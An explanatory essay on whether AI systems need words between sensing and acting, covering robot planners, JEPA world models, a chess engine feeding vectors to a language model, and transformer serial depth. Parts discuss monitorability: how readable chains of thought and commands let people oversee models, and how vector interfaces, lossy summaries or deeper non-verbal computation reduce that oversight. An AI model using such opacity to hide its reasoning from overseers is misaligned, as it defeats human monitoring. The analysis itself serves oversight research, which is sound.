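# Do AI systems need natural language between perception and action? The case for internal representations and the effect on oversight

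## Where language can sit between sensing and acting

Many AI systems put part of their internal state into words before they act. A chatbot writes out its working before it gives an answer. In some robots, a planning module writes a short order, such as "pick up the cup", and a second module turns it into arm movements. Software agents that share a job send each other messages in English. The neural networks inside all of these systems compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Their internal state has to be translated from vectors into words, and usually another network then translates the words back into vectors.

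Engineers have reasons to drop the translation into words, which takes computing time and can lose information. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* compares this loss to the definition a photograph loses when it is digitized. People who supervise AI systems have a reason to keep the translation, because text is the part of the process they can read without special tools. So whether AI systems need the words depends a good deal on where in the process the words appear and what they are for.

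### The control loop

A person might tell a household robot, "Clear away the rubbish, but leave the dishes." *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot that does roughly this. It sorts dishes into one bin and trash into another, and it accepts requests that change the job. Robots of this kind are still far from dependable in ordinary homes. Figure, a humanoid robot maker, reports that its Helix 2.5 system has a 56% success rate on whole household tasks in homes not used in its training. These company figures have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

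The robot runs a control loop: it takes in an observation, updates its internal state, acts, and starts again. In symbols,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = g(h_t).$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the cycles. The observation $o_t$ is all the input that arrives in cycle $t$, such as camera images, joint angles and anything the person has just said. The internal state $h_t$ is everything the robot carries forward from one cycle to the next. The function $f$ computes the new state from the old state and the new observation. The function $g$, the policy, turns the state into an action $a_t$, for example half a second of motor commands.

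The robot needs a state because no single observation is enough. A cereal box hides a plate, a napkin is already in the bin, and the camera image doesn't show an instruction given two minutes ago. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes agents built on language models as controllers that receive only a partial view of their environment. This kind of control problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

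What does $h_t$ have to contain? Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give a precise answer. (Their update also takes in the previous action. The short version above can omit it as long as the policy involves no chance, because $f$ can then work out $a_{t-1}$ from $h_{t-1}$.) Write $H_t$ for the full history of observations and past actions, and $r_t$ for the reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. The state loses nothing that matters if two conditions hold:

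$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t, a_t] = \hat r(h_t, a_t), \qquad \mathbb{P}(h_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = \hat P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The first condition is that the state predicts the expected reward of an action as well as the full history does. The second is that it also predicts the next state as well as the full history does. When both hold, a policy that uses only $h_t$ can do as well as the best policy that uses the full history. The classic state that meets both conditions is a "belief state", which assigns a probability to each situation the world might be in. A window of the last few observations can fail to meet them. In the table example, a robot that keeps only ten seconds of video has lost the words "leave the dishes" by the time it reaches the second plate.

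Both conditions depend only on which information the state preserves, so the same test applies whether the state is a sentence, a vector or a table of probabilities.

### How a network turns a vector into a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A model converts each input token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, mixes in information from other positions in the text, and passes new vectors up. The vector at any one position and layer is called a hidden state, or an activation. (Quanta Magazine uses "hidden state" only for the last one, but researchers who study the insides of networks commonly use it for all of them.) One run from the input to the top layer is called a forward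 pass.

Decoding is the step that produces a word. Call the last hidden state $x$. The model stores a vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, multiplies it with $x$ to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot x)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot x)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw according to $p$, appends it to the input and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end.

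Suppose the robot's planner has written "pick up the" and its last hidden state gives "napkin" a probability of 0.5 and "cup" 0.4. Decoding picks "napkin". That token doesn't record how close "cup" came, and one choice among 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits. The model can recompute its earlier hidden states from the text, but the text and the other inputs determine everything it carries forward. The words an ordinary language model writes are therefore a real part of its state.

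Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, use the same machinery. In Shi and colleagues' robot, the final stage emits continuous motor values, so a VLA of that design can go from image to movement without decoding any words. By contrast, the model in *Actions as Language* (2025) writes the current subtask, then a motion plan, and then the motor commands themselves, number by number, all as text.

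### Six places for words

Language can enter the table-clearing job at six points. A text is inside the loop if the loop itself produced it and a later step of the same loop depends on it. Such a text is a language intermediary.

| Place | Example | What uses it next | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Clear away the rubbish, but leave the dishes" | The robot's planner | Edge |
| The model's own reasoning | "The paper cup is rubbish, the mug is a dish" | The same model, in later forward passes | Inside |
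| Planner's command to the controller | "Pick up the paper cup" | The controller that moves the arm | Inside |
| Message between agents | "Hold the bin open" | A second robot | Inside the pair's joint loop |
| Memory | "I threw away two paper cups" | The same robot, minutes later | Inside |
| Report to a person | "Done, I left the mugs" | The person | Edge |

The instruction affects what the robot does, but a person produced it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction. In its formal setup, the agent exchanges actions and observations with its environment, and the user communicates their wishes through a separate "interaction protocol". The paper deliberately leaves this protocol open, so demonstrations or numerical scores would work just as well as sentences.

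*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a family of robot models, is a good example of reasoning inside the loop. Its VLA writes a short thought, such as "move the gripper to the left", and adds it to its own input before producing a movement. The team ran the same model with and without this thinking, and the robot got noticeably further on long multi-step tasks with it. They attribute the improvement to the thought splitting one hard translation, from a broad instruction to motor values, into two easier ones. The thinking also adds delay. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which has its robot model reason in both words and images, lists this latency as a limitation and lets the model skip the reasoning on some steps.

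The command from planner to controller is the clearest language intermediary of the six. In Shi and colleagues' robot, the planner takes the camera images and the person's request and writes a command of a few words every second, or immediately if the person speaks. The controller computes the movements from the images, the joint positions and the planner's command, and never receives the original request. This design is still in use. In *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026), the planner generates a subtask in words, which the controller receives as its language input at every step.

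The same robot's planner can produce language inside the loop and language at its edge in a single output. It can attach a spoken remark to its command, for example to confirm a request. The software plays the remark through a speech synthesizer and removes it before passing the command to the controller, so only the command can move the arm directly. The remark can still affect later actions if the person hears it and objects, because the objection enters the loop as a new observation.

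Whether a message between agents falls between sensing and acting depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, writes the loop as a memory update and a policy, and gives every agent in a group its own pair. Each agent updates its memory using only its own memory, action and observation, so a message must be an action by the sender and an observation by the receiver. The message is therefore an output or input for each agent, but an internal step for someone responsible for the whole group. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a tighter arrangement, in which one planner assigns tasks to several controllers and the message is the planner's command.

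Robot builders have lately found words most useful for memory. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two memories, one holding a few seconds to about a minute of compressed video and the other a running summary in English for tasks of up to fifteen minutes. The planner reads its previous summary and writes the next one, adding "and picked up a bowl" to "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter" once the robot has the bowl. In kitchen tasks, performance dropped when the researchers removed either memory. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a similar summary, which keeps an object's colour and location only until the robot has finished with the object.

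These systems use whichever format is practical, which is not always text. The model that Torne and colleagues started from represents the robot's current joint positions as text. A history of past positions would have taken too many tokens in that form, so they turned each past position into a single vector, while the robot's record of finished chores is kept in English.

A system can also use words only at its edges. *Helix*, Figure's own description of an earlier model than the one in the 30 homes, presents such a design. A person gives the order in English. Seven to nine times a second, a planner with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) reads the order along with the camera images and condenses everything relevant into one continuous vector. A much smaller controller uses that vector and the latest images to issue joint commands 200 times a second. The planner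 sends the controller no commands in words. The successor in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* keeps this arrangement, and the company shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. A bystander who heard only the order and saw only the result could not distinguish this robot from one that writes itself a command every second.

### Three senses of "needed"

"Does the robot need language?" has at least three meanings, and the table-clearing job gives a different answer for each.

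One question is whether the robot needs words to compute the right action. It seems not to need them for the planner's command. The conditions on $h_t$ don't involve words, and Helix is a working system that uses a vector where other robots use a sentence. However, a network with a fixed number of layers has a limited serial depth, meaning the longest run of dependent steps it can make before it must emit a token, and writing tokens gives it more steps. A hard enough planning problem could require those extra steps, though they would not necessarily have to pass through words.

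"Need" can also mean that the robot performs well only with words, given today's data and training methods. Evidence from Shi and colleagues favours words in this sense, but not conclusively. They trained a "flat" version of their robot on the same data, including the complex requests, but without a planner or written commands. It often defaulted to clearing everything off the table, and it mishandled partial requests such as taking only the yellowish things. Because this version lacked both the planner and its written commands, the comparison cannot show which made the difference. A fair test would keep the planner but replace its sentence with a vector, and Figure's account of Helix includes no such comparison. Written commands also do not guarantee good performance. When the researchers replaced the planner with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, it sometimes issued commands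 like "pick up bermuda triangle".

The remaining meaning of "need" is whether people need the words to oversee the robot. This question came up when Shi and colleagues scored their experiment. A human evaluator, who did not know which system was running, judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. If the person has said to leave the dishes and the planner writes "pick up the plate", the command records the mistake before the robot lifts the plate. The flat versions wrote no commands, so the evaluator had to infer from the arm's behaviour what it was trying to do. The robot's monitorability, or how well an observer can predict its conduct from what it exposes, was therefore lower even when the table ended up equally clean.

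*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) helps to explain why the second and third meanings can apply separately. It describes language as a shared medium because another person or model can read a written trace, reuse it and build on it. The paper proposes a continuous interface that would keep these advantages for robot control. That seems quite achievable for another network, since Helix's controller already uses its planner's vector, but a person cannot read that vector unaided.

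Even when a system does write text, the text can also omit part of what happened. Torne and colleagues found that their robot did worse with a full log of past commands than with a compressed summary. Human demonstrators rarely fail at the same step several times in a row, so a log full of repeated attempts was unlike anything in the training data. Their summary therefore stays unchanged until a step succeeds, which improves the robot's performance but leaves a less complete record of its actions. If the arm knocks a mug three times before it gets hold of the paper cup beside it, the summary will read "I threw away the paper cup".

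## Systems that plan and act without language

Chess programs have planned without words for decades, and some robots now plan their movements the same way. These systems process only numbers between observation and action. They do best when the goal is easy to specify, as it is in chess but often isn't in a kitchen.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define its neural network as a function

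$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The input $s$ is the board position, encoded as grids of numbers, and $\theta$ is the set of network parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a vector that assigns a probability to every move. The value $v$ estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The engine plays better if it searches ahead than if it simply plays the move with the highest probability. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lc0, an open-source engine of the same type, has a rating of about 2,810 Elo (the usual scale of chess strength) without search and about 3,300 when it searches 1,000 positions. With a gap of that size, the searching version should score about 94% of the points in a match between the two.

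The search consists of many short simulated games. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. Silver and colleagues describe the rule for choosing a move in words: it favours moves with a high probability, a high value and few earlier visits. In its standard form, the rule picks the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

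$P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through it. $N(s,a)$ counts those simulations, $N(s)$ counts all simulations that passed through the position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose 36 simulations have passed through a position. Thirty of them tried a knight move with $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.10$, and three tried a pawn push with $P = 0.2$ and $Q = 0.15$. With $c = 1$, the knight move scores about 0.20 and the pawn push 0.45, so the next simulation follows the pawn push. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates $Q$ for every move on the path to it. When its time is up, the engine typically plays the most-visited move.

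The same search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The first term makes the value a better forecast of the result. The second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, which are usually better than the policy's own first guess, and the third keeps the parameters small. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

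Chess suits this method unusually well. The whole board is visible, so the position can serve as the state in the control loop with hardly any memory. The rules determine exactly what each move will do, and every game ends with a clear result that can be used as a score. AlphaZero's skill is also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

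### Planning towards a picture

A robot that plans by looking ahead has to predict the effects of its actions, such as how a cup will slide when a gripper touches it. No set of rules supplies these predictions, so the robot needs a world model, which is a learned model of how a situation will change if the robot takes a given action. One kind of world model generates video of the future. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a vector representation of the future rather than its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains the advantage with an outdoor scene, where a video generator has to place every blade of grass while a JEPA model can focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

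They trained the system in two stages. In the first, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no captions. The training procedure hides patches of a video $y$, which leaves a partial video $x$, and then minimizes

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1.$$

The encoder $E_\theta$ turns the visible patches into vectors. The predictor $P_\phi$ uses these to estimate the vectors for the hidden patches, and $\Delta$ marks where the hidden patches are. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. An encoder that gave every video the same vector would make prediction perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, the team computed the targets with $E_{\bar\theta}$, a slowly changing average of past encoders, and used the operation $\mathrm{sg}$ to stop training from adjusting the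 targets directly.

The second stage adds actions. The team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The only other data were seven numbers per frame giving the gripper's position, its orientation and how far open it was. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded.

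To give the robot a job, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the current camera image into $z_k$ and the photograph into $z_g$, each a grid of vectors with about 360,000 numbers in total. If $s_k$ is the current state of the gripper, the robot looks for the sequence of actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1.$$

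The system predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence of actions and picks the one that would end closest to the goal. It can't try every sequence, so it draws a batch at random, keeps the best ones, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats. It then carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. In a timed test, the robot planned one action ahead and tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. Each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres.

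Assran and colleagues tested the system, without further training, on arms in two laboratories absent from the Droid data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA they had fine-tuned on all of Droid to imitate the recorded movements. The table gives average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
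| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The samples are small, and eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The comparison is also between planning with a world model and imitation, not between words and vectors, because Octo received its goals as images too. Planning did much better whenever the robot had to handle a cup.

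A second comparison used the same planner but replaced V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions with those of Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model. With Cosmos, each action took four minutes, so moving one object would take over an hour. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Both had a 20% success rate at grasping the box.

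The pick-and-place results depended on human help. The robot received three photographs for these tasks: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. People had therefore already divided the job into stages, whereas the planner in Shi and colleagues' robot does this itself by writing instructions such as "pick up the paper cup". Assran and colleagues say that planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up with each imagined step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The robot was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

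Work from 2026 has eased some of these limits. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms, with 6,692 hours of recorded action. The robots plan how to reach the final state shown in a single photograph, including for pick-and-place tasks. Larger models succeeded more often on a real arm. In the manipulation tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often dropped the object. The team also found that prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ along the curve $L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma \ln C} + E$, where $E$ is the error that no amount of compute removes and the other letters are fitted constants. Lower prediction error correlates strongly with success at planning, so for tasks like these, developers can forecast how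 much a larger model will help before training it.

Better design has also improved planning without requiring language between perception and action. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) replaces the grid of image patches with a representation organized around objects, and reports 86.1% success on robot-arm tasks with visual goals, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the 2025 model. A version that kept the patches but used the new predictor reached 58.3%, so the predictor alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 87% to 100% on three of four simpler benchmark tasks, using a model trained to retain information about which action caused each change and how the robot was positioned.

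### What a picture cannot ask for

A photograph is a clumsy way to say "Clear away the rubbish, but leave the dishes." It fixes the place of every mug, while the person doesn't mind where the mugs stand. The request describes a whole set $G$ of acceptable results, and a planner that understood it would minimize the distance to the nearest member of that set:

$$\min_{z \in G} \lVert P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z \rVert_1.$$

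V-JEPA 2-AC handles only the case where $G$ has one member, so an arrangement that would satisfy the person can score badly if a mug is ten centimetres from its place in the photograph.

Some instructions concern more than the final state. "Don't carry the cup over the laptop" restricts the path, but the robot's objective compares only the last predicted state with the goal. "If the milk has gone off, throw it away" depends on the milk's condition, which a camera may not detect. A picture of a closed bin doesn't show whether the paper cup is in it. Someone also has to obtain a photograph of the tidy table before the robot tidies it. An engineer could write a separate mathematical objective for each of these requests, but the person in the kitchen would rather give the instruction in words.

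Assran and colleagues accept this point and suggest aligning world models with language models so that people can state goals in ordinary language. *JEPA Dots* (2026), which presents a world model for language-guided robot control, belongs to this line of work. Such an instruction, like the spoken order to Figure's Helix, is an input to the system rather than a step between perception and action.

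Words may also be useful at the output. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a tradeoff for JEPA's speed. The model produces no viewable image, and software that has not learned to use its vectors, such as a conventional collision checker, cannot interpret them. Converting the vectors into images can partly solve this problem. Zholus and colleagues used a decoder to turn their models' predictions back into video frames, in which the larger models visibly kept better track of objects and contacts.

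### A language model that consults a chess engine

Some jobs need both a specialist system without language and one that can use language. A chess commentator, for example, has to judge a position as well as an engine does and explain it to people. Usually, the engine writes a short report for a language model. Harini and colleagues tested what this report leaves out. Their experiment differs from those that pass vectors between two language models because a chess engine has no vocabulary.

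Both versions of the system combine Qwen3, an open-weight language model, with the chess engine Lc0. The language model can read the board, make and undo moves, and have the engine assess a position. In the text-only version, the engine returns a summary of about 150 tokens, typically its top moves with their probabilities and values. The other version, LLAMIA, receives the same text plus 32 vectors. A small network called LatentBridge converts 1,024 numbers from the engine's second-to-last layer into these vectors, which are the same size as those the language model uses for its tokens.

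The researchers kept the engine frozen throughout training. They first trained LatentBridge alone on 5 million chess positions, so that the language model could name the engine's preferred moves from the vectors. They then trained the language model and LatentBridge together by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers on the tasks. They also trained the text-only version by reinforcement learning, with the same data, rewards and settings.

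Knowing an engine's best move is not enough to complete any of the six tasks. In two of them, the model predicts which move a human player of a given strength would make, first in ordinary online games and then in unusual ones: games by top grandmasters, positions with little time on the clock, and games between badly mismatched players. In two others, it estimates how difficult and how interesting people find a chess puzzle. In the last two, it writes an explanation of a single move and a commentary on a whole game.

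Harini and colleagues call the gap between the two versions the "verbalization debt". The table gives the scores of the 14-billion-parameter models, multiplied by 100 where necessary, and the gap at each of the three model sizes tested.

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and vectors | Gap at 4B | Gap at 8B | Gap at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves, ordinary games | Moves matched | 45 | 53 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
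| Human moves, unusual games | Moves matched | 39 | 49 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation | 45 | 71 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Puzzle interest | Rank correlation | 8 | 52 | 33 | 38 | 44 |
| Explanation of a move | Word overlap with human notes | 33 | 46 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Game commentary | Rating by GPT-4o | 40 | 75 | 29 | 32 | 35 |

A larger language model did not make up for the missing vectors. As model size increased, the gap between models with and without vectors stayed about the same for predicting human moves and grew for puzzles and commentary. On puzzle interest, the smallest model with vectors scored 38, while the largest without them scored 8. The gap also widened during training, which suggests that more training of the same kind would not have closed it.

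Control experiments suggest that the vectors' content made the difference. When the researchers filled the 32 slots with vectors from an ordinary board encoder, the correlation for puzzle interest was only 0.08. When they replaced eight of LLAMIA's 32 vectors with vectors from unrelated positions, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.38. A version that received the vectors without the text did almost as well as the full system but occasionally lost track of the board.

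The two versions also used the engine differently, according to a classification by GPT-4o. The text-only model adopted the engine's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the task. LLAMIA varied its approach by task. When predicting a human move, it most often consulted the engine and then chose a different move. When writing commentary, it most often tried out an alternative move and compared the results. LLAMIA also called the engine less often, 1.9 times per question compared with 2.9, so the extra vectors did not make it slower.

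Twelve experienced players then judged the results and preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72% of 180 comparisons. Using vectors internally also made the comments more informative, especially for complicated positions. When players read a comment on such a position and estimated who was winning, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's evaluation at 0.69 for LLAMIA's comments and 0.28 for the text-only version's. For simple positions the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.79.

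The paper's results need some caution because it gives two different values for several of LLAMIA's scores at 14 billion parameters: 49 and 57 for unusual games, 0.71 and 0.67 for puzzle difficulty, and 45.8 and 50.3 for explanations. LLAMIA is ahead with either value. One table also has a placeholder where a number should be. The abstract states that LLAMIA matches or exceeds specialist systems on every task, but a specialist scored 55 on ordinary human moves and LLAMIA scored 53. The commentary scores come from the same kind of GPT-4o rating that served as the training reward, so both versions may have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. The human study reduces this concern, though it was small.

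A more basic limit is that the experiment tested only one kind of written summary. Harini and colleagues argue that puzzle interest depends on the engine's full distribution over moves, for which they say text has no equivalent. But that distribution is a list of numbers for a few dozen legal moves, and a longer report could print it. The researchers tried rewording the engine's statistics in more natural language, which helped little, but they report no training run with a much fuller summary. The text-only model could read the same board from which the engine computes its vectors, so it had every fact about the position. It lacked the result of the engine's computation in a form it could use. The verbalization debt is therefore a finding about performance with present methods, and it leaves open whether a richer text would have been enough.

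Nearly all the evidence also comes from chess. The researchers repeated only one task, predicting human moves, in Go, using the engine KataGo. At 14 billion parameters, the version with vectors matched 48% of the moves of intermediate players and 50% of those of strong amateurs, while the version with text alone matched 36% and 39%. A robot's sensor readings and a warehouse scheduler's plans might be easier or harder to put into words than a chess position.

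### Does general reasoning need words?

Chess engines and robot arms have narrow skills, so they do not show whether broader reasoning requires language. Evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, suggests that some of it does not. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) discusses patients with global aphasia, who can barely speak or understand speech. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes. Brain imaging of healthy people also supports this conclusion, as the areas that respond to language are largely inactive during many such tasks.

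Clinical evidence on whether reasoning depends on language is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes a test in which patients had to discover the rules for sorting a set of cards. Seventy percent found at least two of the six rules, but none of those with a severe comprehension deficit did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* traces the dispute back to the early aphasia researchers and recommends separating the non-verbal tasks that aphasia clearly impairs from those it hardly affects. Both sets of findings can be right, because a stroke large enough to destroy comprehension may also damage neighbouring tissue needed for reasoning. Poor average scores therefore don't show that reasoning depends on language, but a single patient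 who reasons well without language does show that reasoning can survive its loss.

Patients who can still reason about varied subjects after a brain injury has disabled their language faculty show that a physical system can reason without a working language faculty. They don't show that it can acquire this ability without language, because they spoke normally for decades before their injury, and language may have shaped the concepts they still use. The finding also doesn't carry over to language models, which learned from text and have no separate reasoning system known to survive the loss of language.

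LeCun claims more than the aphasia evidence shows. He holds that machines should learn how the world works mainly by observing it and should plan in learned representations. He also holds that language models trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. The V-JEPA 2 experiments support his view of learning and planning, at least for short tasks with a visible goal. They don't test his claim about language models, because none of the competing planners was a language model.

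A defender of language models can also accept the case for non-verbal representations and connect them to a language model. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and the combined system achieved state-of-the-art results for its size in answering questions about video. LLAMIA similarly gives a language model vectors from the chess engine Lc0. Lc0 cannot write game commentary on its own, and the language model scored 0.13 out of 1 on this task when trained without the engine and 0.75 with the engine's vectors.

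## Why language models write down intermediate steps

AlphaZero can look many moves ahead because a search program runs its neural network thousands of times and stores the results in a tree. An ordinary language model has no such program. It has to produce a token before its network runs again, and that token is the only thing passed from the network's last layer to its first layer in the next run. The steps a model writes down are therefore part of its computation, even if no one reads them.

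### The way back to the first layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In these networks, each position in the text can read the hidden states of earlier positions through attention, which takes a weighted average of them. Number the positions $i$ and the layers $\ell$. In slightly simplified form, a transformer computes

$$h_i^{\ell} = f^{\ell}\Big(h_i^{\ell-1},\ \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell}\, v^{\ell}(h_j^{\ell-1})\Big).$$

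The weight $\alpha_{ij}^{\ell}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the function $v^{\ell}$ selects what it takes, and $f^{\ell}$ performs the rest of the layer's computation. Every hidden state on the right-hand side comes from the previous layer, at the same position or an earlier one. The equation therefore lets information move to later layers and later positions, but never back to earlier layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a transformer's only channel from later layers to earlier ones is its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer.

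Suppose a model with 100 layers has to carry out 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one, and each layer can do one step. After step 100, the result is at the top of the stack. The next position can read hidden states from near the top, but only with its own top layers, which leaves no layers for further steps. So the model has to emit a token that records the result. The next forward pass takes in that token at layer 1 and does steps 101 to 200. The whole calculation takes at least ten passes, with a token between passes, and more if an intermediate result is too long to fit in one token.

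A model's serial depth, the number of steps it can run one after another, limits only calculations that it cannot regroup into fewer rounds. Many long calculations can be regrouped. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but a network can add them in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Other calculations have no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large number whose factors are secret. Some cryptographic puzzles rely on nobody knowing how to skip ahead in this sequence.

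### Counting the steps

"One step per layer" is a rough unit, since some layers contain more sequential work than others. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, replace it with a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or depth a problem requires. They break the network's computation $f_\theta$ into gates, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. The depth of a circuit of such gates is its longest path from input to output. The depth of the network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

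$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $P$ ranges over the paths through a circuit $C$, and $C$ ranges over circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a circuit could use a huge table listing the answer to every input. A sum of $n$ numbers counts as about $\log_2 n$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

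Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is probably infeasible, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

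Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using a slightly different set of gates:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of entries in a hidden state and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. A model with 100 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 262,144 tokens has a depth of about $100 \times (52 + 18 + 17) = 8{,}700$. Doubling the size of the hidden states adds only 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

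According to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, and none that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Since then, models have gained most of their additional sequential computation by writing longer chains of thought rather than by adding layers.

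Both papers measure depth from one readable point to the next, so the result can depend heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, generates text by refining a draft over many rounds instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and at 28.6 times if they don't. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned it by imitating material that people can understand, and if the developers have not since added new symbols or made the model interpret its tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training starts, but it still counts a chain of thought as readable if later training turns it into gibberish.

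### What a model cannot do without intermediate tokens

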